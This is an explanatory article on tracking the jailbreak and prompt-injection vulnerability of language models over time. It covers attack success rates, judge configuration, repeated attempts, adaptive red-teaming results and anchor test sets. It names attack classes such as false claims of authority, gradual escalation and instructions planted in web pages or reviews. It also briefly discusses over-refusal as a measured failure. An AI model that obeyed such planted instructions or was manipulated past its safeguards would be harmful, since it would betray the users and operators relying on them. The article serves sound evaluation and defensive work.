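# Tracking how easily language models can be manipulated past their safety rules as the models change

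## What is being tracked, and why one test goes out of date

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a stranger's computer, and usually add filters to catch what the training misses. People try to get past these defences and often succeed. A system's manipulability is how easily someone can get it to break its safety rules, either by writing to it or by planting text that it reads.

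A model's manipulability changes over time. A developer releases a new version of the model, the company that runs the product loosens a filter, or somebody posts a new trick on a forum. Any of these can make a test result from March wrong by September, even if the product still has the same name. Tracking manipulability therefore requires testing repeatedly and working out why the results changed, which is harder than the testing.

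### The system under test

A tester always measures a target system, which is the model together with its system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product, which users normally do not see), its settings, its filters and monitors, and any tools it can use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a reply as depending on the message and on a configuration, which includes the system prompt, the maximum length of a reply and the temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is. On that definition, a company that edits its system prompt has a different target system, even if the model is unchanged.

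Safeguards are the measures meant to stop harmful use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists three kinds: training the model to refuse, filtering the user's messages and the model's replies, and monitoring the model's reasoning before any reply appears. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adds access controls and offline monitoring in a 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5. It also warns that its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous uses, may change in response to feedback. Such a change can happen without a new model name.

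A model's perfect safety score can be due entirely to filters. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) put 2,680 prompts to each of 14 models, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because moderation software blocked every prompt before either model could answer. Those scores show that the software worked, but they don't show how the models behave without it. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers, to simulate how a motivated attacker would encounter each one. This is sensible, but it means that filters may account for part of the gap between an open and a closed model on its index.

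A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work on only one request. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most" (FAR.AI's is three quarters). In a prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user.

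### From request to verdict

Suppose a cookery school runs a chat assistant and has told it never to reveal the recipe for the house sauce. A tester asks for the recipe directly, and the assistant declines. The tester then repeats the request using a class of attack in which the writer falsely claims authority. The input filter lets the message through. The model replies with four of the sauce's six ingredients and no quantities, and the output filter lets the reply through too.

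The judge, a person or very often another language model, needs a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Suppose a school's assistant must keep a sauce recipe secret, and its reply names a secret ingredient but doesn't reveal enough to make the sauce. The attack succeeded if the rule forbids naming any secret ingredient, but failed if the rule only forbids giving a reader enough to make the sauce. The school cares whether people can make the sauce, so the judge uses the second rule and records a failure. If the tester tries 500 such requests and the judge records 20 successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 4%. If the assistant also reads customer reviews, the tester can measure prompt injection by running another set with the instruction hidden in a review.

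That 4% means little without the attack set, the success rule and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an ASR, despite its name, reflects goals reached rather than attacks that worked. A tester who tries each request fifty times, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will report a higher ASR than one who tries once. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used prompt injection to try to make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, perform five unwanted tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25.

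### Three ways to get from 4% to 8%

In September the tester runs the sauce test again and gets 8%. The table uses invented figures to show three ways the rise could have happened.

| What happened since March | What stayed the same | March | September | Is the assistant easier to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school switched to a cheaper output filter | Attacks, requests, judge | 20 of 500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | Yes |
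| Attackers found a new class of attack, and the tester added it | Assistant, requests, judge | 20 of 500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | Yes, though the school changed nothing |
| The tester reworded the judge's instructions | Assistant, attacks, even the stored replies | 20 of 500 (4%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | No |

The school's best response depends on what changed. It might put the old filter back or build a defence against the new attack, but if only the judge has changed, it should leave the assistant alone.

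A newer version of a model is not necessarily harder to manipulate. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports tests of three Claude models against the same two families of attack. The attacks succeeded in 8.19% of attempts on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, compared with 2.72% on Fable 5.

New attacks can also change the score when the model stays the same. In CAISI's tests, the strongest ready-made attack hijacked an agent 11% of the time, and the strongest one that red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) then developed for the same model succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks also change outside the laboratory, as ten months of time-stamped prompts in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) show. An attack may circulate for a year before a tester adds it, in which case a chart of scores by date shows the jump when the attack was added, long after the risk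 rose.

The reworded judge has a close parallel in real data. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 test requests once. A single judge model then scored those same replies under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the wording, the share of replies counted as harmful ranged from 3.9% to 7.8% for Kimi K2.5 and from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3. Zhang does not establish which wording is right, but that hardly matters for tracking, because changing the wording halfway through a series is enough to create a false trend. Changing the rule for what counts as success has the same effect. When Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, counted only harmful replies instead of every non-refusal, the reported rate for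 one model dropped from 59.4% to 21.3%.

A small judge error can double a low score. Suppose the assistant actually gives way 4% of the time, and the judge catches every real success but also flags about 4 in every 100 harmless replies. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected ASR then gives a measured score of roughly 8%. As *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) puts it, "A judge score is not a property of the target model alone." According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), differences in score should ideally come mainly from the target model rather than from quirks of the judge or of the program that runs the test.

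To find out which explanation of a score is true, the tester has to change one thing at a time, which requires good records. If the old replies were stored, a new judge can score them. The tester can also run old attacks on the new system and, if the developer still offers the old system, new attacks on that. A score that stays at 4% needs the same scrutiny as one that rises, because a better filter and better attacks in the same month can cancel out. Scores also vary by chance, since a model can answer the same message differently on two occasions.

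### Fixed, regression and adaptive tests

A fixed benchmark is a set of test items that its makers publish once and everyone then uses. HarmBench, the source of Zhang's 400 requests, is a common one. Because every system faces the same items, a fixed benchmark is useful for comparing systems or tracking one system over time, as long as the judge and settings also stay the same. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker will manage. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection with a benchmark's own fixed attacks and saw success rates as low as 1%. When they used a search program that kept revising its attacks, the rate rose above 95% for both defences. The red-team study of the Claude models found a similar gap. A fixed family of attacks scored near zero on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successful ones.

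In software engineering, a regression test reruns old failures to check that they have not come back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of core cases and previously observed failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change, and the tester compares the results with earlier baselines. This catches old jailbreaks that still work on a new model. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), for example, a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unmodified on the new model. A pass is less informative, because the developer may have repaired the underlying weakness or may only have trained the model to recognise those particular messages, and rerunning them cannot distinguish the two.

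In an adaptive evaluation, a person or program changes the attack in response to how the system answers, within an attack budget of attempts, turns, money or hours. This test comes closest to a real adversary. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to let almost no attacks through. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

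A successful attack in such a test proves that the system can be broken, but a failed one proves much less, because the next attacker may be more skilled or more patient. Results from adaptive attacks are also hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues used each defence's original test set-up and whichever attack they thought most likely to work, and they caution that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. Contest results are hard to compare from year to year too, because the entrants change and may have studied the previous winners.

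### Relevance against comparability

Static benchmarks allow standardized comparison but cannot test for new kinds of attack, as *RACC* (2026) notes in passing. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from this trade-off.

*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons why an unchanging test goes out of date: developers fix the weaknesses that known attacks exploit, test items leak into training data, and attackers invent new methods. Leakage is probably the worst of these for a long series, because the score improves in a way that looks exactly like progress. Tests also fall behind the products they cover. When CAISI adopted AgentDojo, a public test suite for agent hijacking, it added planted tasks for running untrusted code, bulk theft of user data and automated phishing, and the agent frequently complied. According to an Anthropic paper of November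 2026, reported in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026), tests of a single prompt may also miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

But when the test changes, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Naphade and colleagues rewrote the prompts of a 2024 benchmark and ran the same models on the English items of both editions. A single judge scored the responses from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69 on the old prompts and 0.49 on the new ones. Anyone who saw the first score one year and the second the next would conclude that the model had become much less safe, even though it hadn't changed. Subtracting a constant wouldn't fix this, because the size of the drop varied by model. The average drop was 0.06, but Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 while Grok 4.3 fell only from 0.74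 to 0.72, which reversed their ranking.

Some scales for rating jailbreaks are designed to change over time. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak by what it adds to the tools that attackers already have. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real software flaw. The jailbreak rates as severe in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but zero today, when every scanner detects it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale with a similar moving baseline, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* observes that a zero in 2026 will probably not mean the same as a zero in 2028. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it makes scores hard to compare over several years.

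Public trackers can at least label their editions. Artificial Analysis keeps its launch results in a dated article, separate from the live leaderboard, and plans versions with more sophisticated attacks. FAR.AI has numbered its standard 1.0 and intends to raise it as attacks evolve. Labels help readers avoid mixing editions, but they don't show how results from one edition compare with results from another. To make that comparison, a tester needs an anchor set of items that stay the same in every round, alongside a renewed set of items that the tester replaces to keep up with current attacks.

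The work then goes in this order:

1. Define the target system, the success rule and the attack budget.
2. Build the attack set, with its anchor items and its renewed ones.
3. Check the judge against careful human verdicts.
4. Write down the triggers, the events that must lead to a new test, such as a new model version or a changed filter.
5. Schedule further tests for the quiet periods, because attackers go on learning when the product does not change.
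6. Analyse whether a difference between two rounds is larger than chance would produce.
7. Link the old edition of the test to the new one with a bridge run, in which the same system takes both.
8. Act on a worse result, and publish the record.

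## Defining the quantity to be measured

If the recipe assistant gave way on 20 of 500 requests, its failure rate on those requests was 4%. The school wants to know how often it would give way to the people who might really try to get past its rules. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 4% as an estimate of that wider rate, and they argue that testers often leave the wider rate undefined. They compare this to clinical trials, where survival among the enrolled patients matters mainly for what it implies about future patients.

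### What an attack success rate estimates

In their notation, L is the target system and P is a harmful request in its plain form. The reply is R = L(P; φ), where φ is the configuration. An attack is a transformation τ that turns P into a new message, τ(P). Sending P unaltered counts as the simplest attack. For each request in a set D, the judge J returns 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the simplest case, the ASR is the share of 1s.

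The tester has all of these to hand. What they estimate depends on three further things, which together make up a probabilistic threat model.

| What the tester wants to know about | What the tester actually has | For the recipe assistant |
|---|---|---|
| s, the success criterion, applied without error | J, the judge | Whether a reply gives the reader enough to make the sauce |
| 𝒟, the distribution of harmful goals | D, the requests in the test | Everything that people after the recipe might ask for, in realistic proportions |
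| C, the conditions of attack | The attacks as the tester ran them | One message from a member of the public who cannot see the system prompt |

The quantity itself is the attack success probability, α. For a single attempt with one method of attack, it is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], for P picked at random from 𝒟.

If a tester picks a request at random from the ones that matter and makes one attack under the stated conditions, α is the chance that the reply actually meets the success criterion. If the tester made up all 500 requests in one afternoon, D may not closely resemble 𝒟, and the 4% may be a poor estimate of α even with a perfect judge.

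A precise definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule that counts a reply as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Two teams could apply that rule and agree on every verdict, but their scores would have nothing to do with safety.

### When two rates are comparable

Suppose one group of doctors reports three-year survival on the old treatment, and another reports two-year survival on the new one. Enrolling more patients would not make those figures comparable. The comparison lacks what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which requires that the two values of α be worth comparing. They also require measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately measure its own α.

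Published comparisons can fail the first requirement. In a 2023 study that Chouldechova's team re-examined, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an older one. They took one reply to each request for the older attack but 392 for their own, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising of the 392 for the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, it will succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore can't show which attack is better.

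A measurement can be invalid because the judge makes errors or because the "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activities, comparing each with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found that one request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. The earlier study had reported its highest success rate, over 0.80, in this category and concluded that OpenAI's models were especially weak there.

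Running the same test procedure twice does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the test items may have leaked into the training data between rounds. A fair comparison also does not always require an identical procedure. A tester can use different items to look for the same kind of abuse in an English and a French service, as long as the definition of abuse is the same.

Reusing attacks can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. Some published success rates come from attacks that testers tuned on the system they were scoring, and others from attacks tuned on a different system. A tester who tunes attacks on the March version and reruns them on the September version gets one rate of each kind. The September rate may be lower only because the attacks no longer suit the model, even though an hour of new tuning would restore it.

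### What repeated sampling does to the rate

To find out how much the number of tries matters, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang's set-up on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 requests. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. Decoding settings, such as temperature, control how the model picks each next word.

The attack success rate (ASR) for individual replies stayed at about 0.2 under nearly every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. But when the team counted a request as a success if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the ASR rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

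The results for individual requests show why. At low temperatures, many requests have almost no chance of success. At higher temperatures, the chance falls for many requests but rises slightly above zero for others, so the average hardly changes. But a request with even a small chance will probably succeed at least once in 49 tries. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but this evidence suggests that the settings mattered mostly because the attacker also had many tries.

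The team then measured how often an attacker could succeed without any jailbreak technique. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports success over many tries should also report the success rate of the unaltered requests over the same number of tries.

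The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, defines a "resilience gap" as the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same evaluators for both. The gap helps isolate the attack's effect, but it shouldn't be used alone. A system that drops from 95% acceptable replies to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that drops from 50% to 45% has a gap of only 5, even though it is worse in both conditions.

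### Success within k attempts

Success per attempt is the simplest measure, and it suits an attacker who gets one chance, such as someone who plants a single email. It is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because one reply is only one of the answers a model might give (Zhou and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*). Most attackers can try again, so testers often report the share of goals an attacker reaches within k attempts.

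The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's published report on its testing of the model) includes a test of this kind by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan took the attacks from a public arena where thousands of expert red-teamers refine their methods, selecting those that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

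If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ. That gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, well above what Gray Swan measured. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder than others. The last column of this table shows an invented mixture in which attempts have a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and always fail in the other 37%.

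| Attempts | Measured | Every scenario at 4.7% | Invented mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The easier scenarios break early, and most later attempts fail because the remaining scenarios rarely break. Any variation in difficulty lowers the curve below the equal-chance line in this way. The mixture fits well, but so would many others. A hundred attempts can't show whether the last 37% of scenarios are unbreakable or just very hard to break. Attempts on the same scenario may also fail for a shared reason, which would flatten the curve further.

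A series therefore has to use the same k throughout. If the tester allowed one attempt in March and ten in September, Opus 4.5 would appear seven times easier to manipulate even if the model had not changed. No formula can correct for this afterwards, because the correction depends on how difficulty varies between scenarios, and that may change from one version to the next.

The choice of k also affects how large an improvement looks. Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 on prompt injection in coding tasks. Both models used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 17.7% of the time with one attempt and 70% with 200. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 0.3% and 10%. It is fair to describe Opus 4.5 as 59 times more robust, based on one attempt,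 or seven times more robust, based on 200.

Even the direction of the change can depend on the number of attempts. In a similar test on computer-use tasks, extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate on Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1% for one attempt, but for 200 attempts the rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. The safeguards seem to have helped against a casual attacker but not a persistent one. The 200-attempt rates match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the apparent increase may come from a single scenario. It seems best to report results at two fixed values of k, one small and one large, since the test can be too easy or too hard at a single value to show any change.

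Tests of agents also need a rule for which attacks to count in the denominator. Anthropic's browser tests plant hostile text in web pages, and a model may never open some of those pages, depending on how it navigates. The company therefore divides by the number of attacks the model encountered. Dividing by all the planted attacks would make a model look more robust simply because it failed to find some of the pages.

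### Refusals and whole conversations

All of these rates depend on what counts as a success, and a common shortcut is to count any reply that isn't a refusal. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, warns against this shortcut and against testing only with single messages. It proposes measuring whether a reply makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be.

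Questions about suicide and self-harm clearly show the problem with scoring only refusals. A model that refuses all of them gets a perfect score, but Anthropic says that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). On biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate questions while withholding operational details that would make harm easier. A judge who only looks for refusals can't tell whether an answer does both.

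Counting refusals can also exaggerate the danger. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) notes that a reply may contain no refusal and still be incomplete or technically useless, and Mitra's figures for the Gemma models suggest that such replies can make up a large part of a reported rate. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal users, acknowledges that detecting refusals also can't fully capture whether a reply was appropriate, especially if it combines refusal-like wording with real support.

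A model can refuse more harmful requests simply by refusing more of everything, so Anthropic measures unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. Artificial Analysis also scores both in its index. In one test described in the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic gave its coding assistant 49 malicious requests and 61 harmless or dual-use ones (dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful applications), running each ten times. After Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder to check files for malicious content, refusals of malicious requests rose from 77.8% to 97.35%. Success on the other requests also rose, from 93.07% to 96.52%, so the assistant was not just refusing more of everything.

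Tests that use single messages can miss manipulation because people often extract harmful material gradually. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question might seem acceptable on its own. To test for this, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so conversations can develop differently on each run. If any reply is inappropriate, the whole conversation counts as a failure.

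The difference can be large. Cisco measured success rates of 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations on the same model. But conversation length raises the same problem as k, since a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. A rate for five turns is therefore not comparable with a rate for twenty. A more skilful simulated user will also raise the rate without any change in the system under test. The tester also has to decide whether the user may start again after a refusal.

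Judging each reply separately can also miss a successful manipulation. Suppose the recipe assistant reveals two ingredients in each of three replies and the quantities in a fourth. The user can then make the sauce by combining the four replies, though no single reply is enough. The success rule should therefore cover both each reply and everything the user has learned by the end of the conversation.

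### Expert hours and money

Rates measure how often attacks succeed, but a serious attacker may care more about how long it takes to find a method that keeps working. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, therefore measures the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. In the results Davies presented in *State of Jailbreaks*, this time ranged from minutes to hours. This measure is closer to what a defender wants to know, because a safeguard's value lies partly in how much effort an attacker needs to get past it.

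The measure's weakness is that the hours depend on the expert. A skilled person with good tools and a record of earlier jailbreaks will finish sooner than a newcomer. A team that repeats the work six months later will have learned from its first attempt, and a shorter time may reflect that learning. Using a different team makes it hard to separate differences between the people from differences between the systems. Few experts are available, so the figure for one system may be based on a handful of searches.

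FAR.AI automates the search and measures the cost in money. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The team built a toolkit of 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support it, 17 transform the content and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team tested each model on a sample of 1,000 assembled at random and 500 assembled with expert guidance, in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The toolkit excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

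A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
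| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The simplest version of this cost is the price of testing one combination divided by the share of combinations that are universal. About one random combination in 16 was universal against Grok, and about one in 56 against Gemini. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for redundant combinations. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of estimating the cost change the dollar figures but not the ranking of the models.

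When the search finds no universal jailbreaks, the tester has no measured share to divide by and can only estimate an upper limit on it. For example, if 0.3% of the combinations were universal, 1,000 random ones would all fail about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, the true share is therefore unlikely to be much higher than 0.3%, but it could be anything lower, including zero. This gives only a lower limit on the cost. "More than $14,000" means that an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much, and might spend any amount without success.

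The floor depends on how extensively the tester searched. If 2,000 random combinations had failed instead of 1,000, the floor would be roughly twice as high for the same system. A rise in the floor from one round to the next is evidence of better safeguards only if the search stayed the same size. The floor also can't be used to rank Fable 5 against Sol, since neither has a measured cost.

A dollar measure can also change for reasons unrelated to how easily the model is manipulated. The cost is in credits for the developers' paid services, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, so a developer that halved its prices would make its model look cheaper to break. A tester can avoid this by recording the number of attempts and the amount of text as well as the price. The headline figure also leaves out the expert's time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*,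 FAR.AI cautions that the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find with its tools, not what anyone would pay for one.

The random search is still a useful substitute for a better attacker, at least for finding weak points. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, random and expert-guided attacks had closely matching patterns of success (a rank correlation of 0.93). Experts found far more jailbreaks, but mostly where the random search had already succeeded. A tester might therefore use an inexpensive automated search to decide where experts should look.

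A single total can hide opposite changes in different domains. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many or more in the other four domains. The threshold can hide changes too. An attack drops out of the count if its success rate falls from 76% to 74% of requests, but a fall from 74% to 10% doesn't affect the count. Testers who publish the count should keep the underlying success rates.

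### A measurement specification

For most teams, I'd use the rate per attempt and the rate within a fixed k as the main measures in the series, because they are easy enough to repeat on the same items. I'd add the conversation rate if the product is a chat assistant. Expert searches are worth adding occasionally to check that the routine attacks haven't become too weak.

The specification below is for the recipe assistant, and its numbers are illustrative. The real document would attach the files it names, because a second team should be able to run the test from it without asking the first team anything.

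| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often can a member of the public get enough information to make the secret sauce? |
| Target system | Model version, full system prompt, temperature, maximum reply length, tools, and the version and settings of both filters. All safeguards stay on. |
| Goals | 500 requests for the recipe or for missing parts of it, in proportions that match real attempts in the school's logs. Attach the file. |
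| Success rule | By the end of the attempt, the user has enough to make the sauce. Naming one ingredient is not enough. If a filter blocks the reply, the attack has failed. |
| Judge | Model version, settings and full instructions, with the rule for sending doubtful cases to a person. |
| Attacker's position | Can send messages and read replies. Cannot see the system prompt, the filters or the model's reasoning. |
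| Attacks | Version of the attack set, the class of each attack, and the system on which the testers tuned it. |
| Rate per attempt | One attack on each request, in a fresh conversation. Divide successes by 500. |
| Rate within 10 attempts | Ten attacks on each request, in a fixed order and in fresh conversations. The request counts once if any attempt succeeds. Also send the unaltered request ten times, as a baseline. |
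| Conversation rate | One conversation per request, with up to eight messages from a named user-simulating program and no restarts. Apply the success rule to all the replies together. |
| Expert search, once a year | Two testers with 20 hours each look for one method that works on more than three quarters of the requests. Record the hours used, or "none found in 40 hours". |
| Harmless requests | 200 ordinary cookery questions. Report the share that the assistant answers properly. |
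| Technical failures | Retry a request that times out, up to three times. Report any that remain separately, and never count them as refusals. |
| Results | Counts and percentages for each measure and each class of attack. Do not average the measures into one score. |
| Records | Every message, reply, filter decision and verdict, with its date and the settings in force. |
| Changes | A changed entry starts a new series for every measure it affects, until a bridge run links the old series to the new one. |

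## Choosing and renewing the attacks

The specification for the recipe assistant requires a file of attacks, and the score depends largely on which attacks it contains. To keep up with attackers while keeping scores comparable, the tester can run three tests side by side and report their results separately.

| | Anchor set | Renewed set | Adaptive attacker with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether the system's response to the same attacks has changed | How well the system resists attacks now in circulation | What an attacker can find by learning from the system's replies |
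| How to sample it | Equal numbers for each pairing of harm category and attack class | The same pairings, filled with recent attacks | The same harm categories, with the attacker free to choose the class |
| Who may see it | The test team only | The test team, then the developer after the round | The developer may know the method, and gets the transcripts after the round |
| When to retire it | An item when it is faulty or has leaked, and the whole set when nearly every system passes it | Each item after a fixed number of rounds | The attacker's version, when a newer one finds clearly more on an unchanged system |

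Comparing the three results helps to explain a change in the attack success rate. If the rate rises on the renewed set but not on the anchor set, attackers have probably improved while the system stayed the same. If it rises on both, the system has probably become weaker. If it rises only for the adaptive attacker, this suggests that the system has a weakness no circulating attack exploits yet, or that the adaptive attacker has become stronger.

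### How quickly fixed attacks go stale

The clearest measurement of ageing comes from *JailbreaksOverTime*, a paper published in April 2025. Researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and sorted them by date. They trained a detector, a program that flags jailbreaks, on the first month only. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

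That result is about a filter, but it matters for tests too. The filter was trained only on the first month's attacks, and a test set frozen in that month would also contain only those attacks.

The drift was fairly slow, however, and the old detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks at the end. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human ones, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a stricter setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. This suggests a tester can renew part of the attack set at intervals instead of replacing the whole set each month.

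Today's attacks may change faster. The researchers included only single-message jailbreaks written by people, and they used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate when some of them spread. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. If attackers did try, a fixed set of attacks would probably become outdated sooner.

Attacks developed against a particular model can succeed far more often than known ones. In CAISI's tests of January 2025, new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% against agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random selection of tasks in a simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The attacks also worked in three other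 simulated settings, so the red-teamers had not merely fitted them to individual tasks.

That model is now several generations old, so the 81% doesn't apply to current systems. But the case shows how a fixed test can mislead. The improvement over the earlier Sonnet was real, but it covered only attacks that were already known.

Repeated attempts alone raised the attack success rate from 57% to 80% in CAISI's tests, so a tester who adds new attacks and allows more attempts in the same round can't tell how much each change contributed.

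### The anchor set

The items in an anchor set should cover every combination of harm category and attack class. For the recipe assistant, the tester might use two kinds of request (for the whole recipe or for one missing part) and five classes of attack, including false claims of authority, fictional framing and gradual escalation over several messages. With 25 items for each of the ten combinations, the anchor set has 250 items, half of the 500 in the specification.

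Equal cells let the tester see each class separately, but real attackers don't use the classes equally. An overall rate therefore needs weights:

overall ASR = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the success rate in cell i, and wᵢ is that cell's share of real attempts. Suppose there are only two cells: false authority, which makes up 80% of real attempts and succeeds 2% of the time, and escalation, which makes up 20% and succeeds 20% of the time. The overall rate is 5.6%. If the tester later decides that the two are equally common, the rate becomes 11%, although the assistant is no easier to manipulate by either method, so the weights should stay fixed within a series.

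Which of two systems looks better can depend on the mix of harm categories in the test. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) ran contests in which one model attacked and another defended. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, but never approved a research paper because of a forged authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the secret in 3 of 60 contests and approved the paper in 26 of 60. A test would therefore favour Gemini if it included more attempts to extract secrets, and Opus if it included more forged authority.

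Only the test team should see the anchor items, because a developer could train on them, even by accident. Scale AI's *Fortress* has just over 1,000 expert-written attacks in three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. As a compromise, Scale AI has published 500 of them and keeps others private to prevent leakage. If a new model improves on the public items but not on similar private ones, it was probably trained on the public items.

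Attacks are harder to keep secret when testing a hosted model, because its developer receives every message the tester sends. The tester should get the developer's written agreement not to train on these messages.

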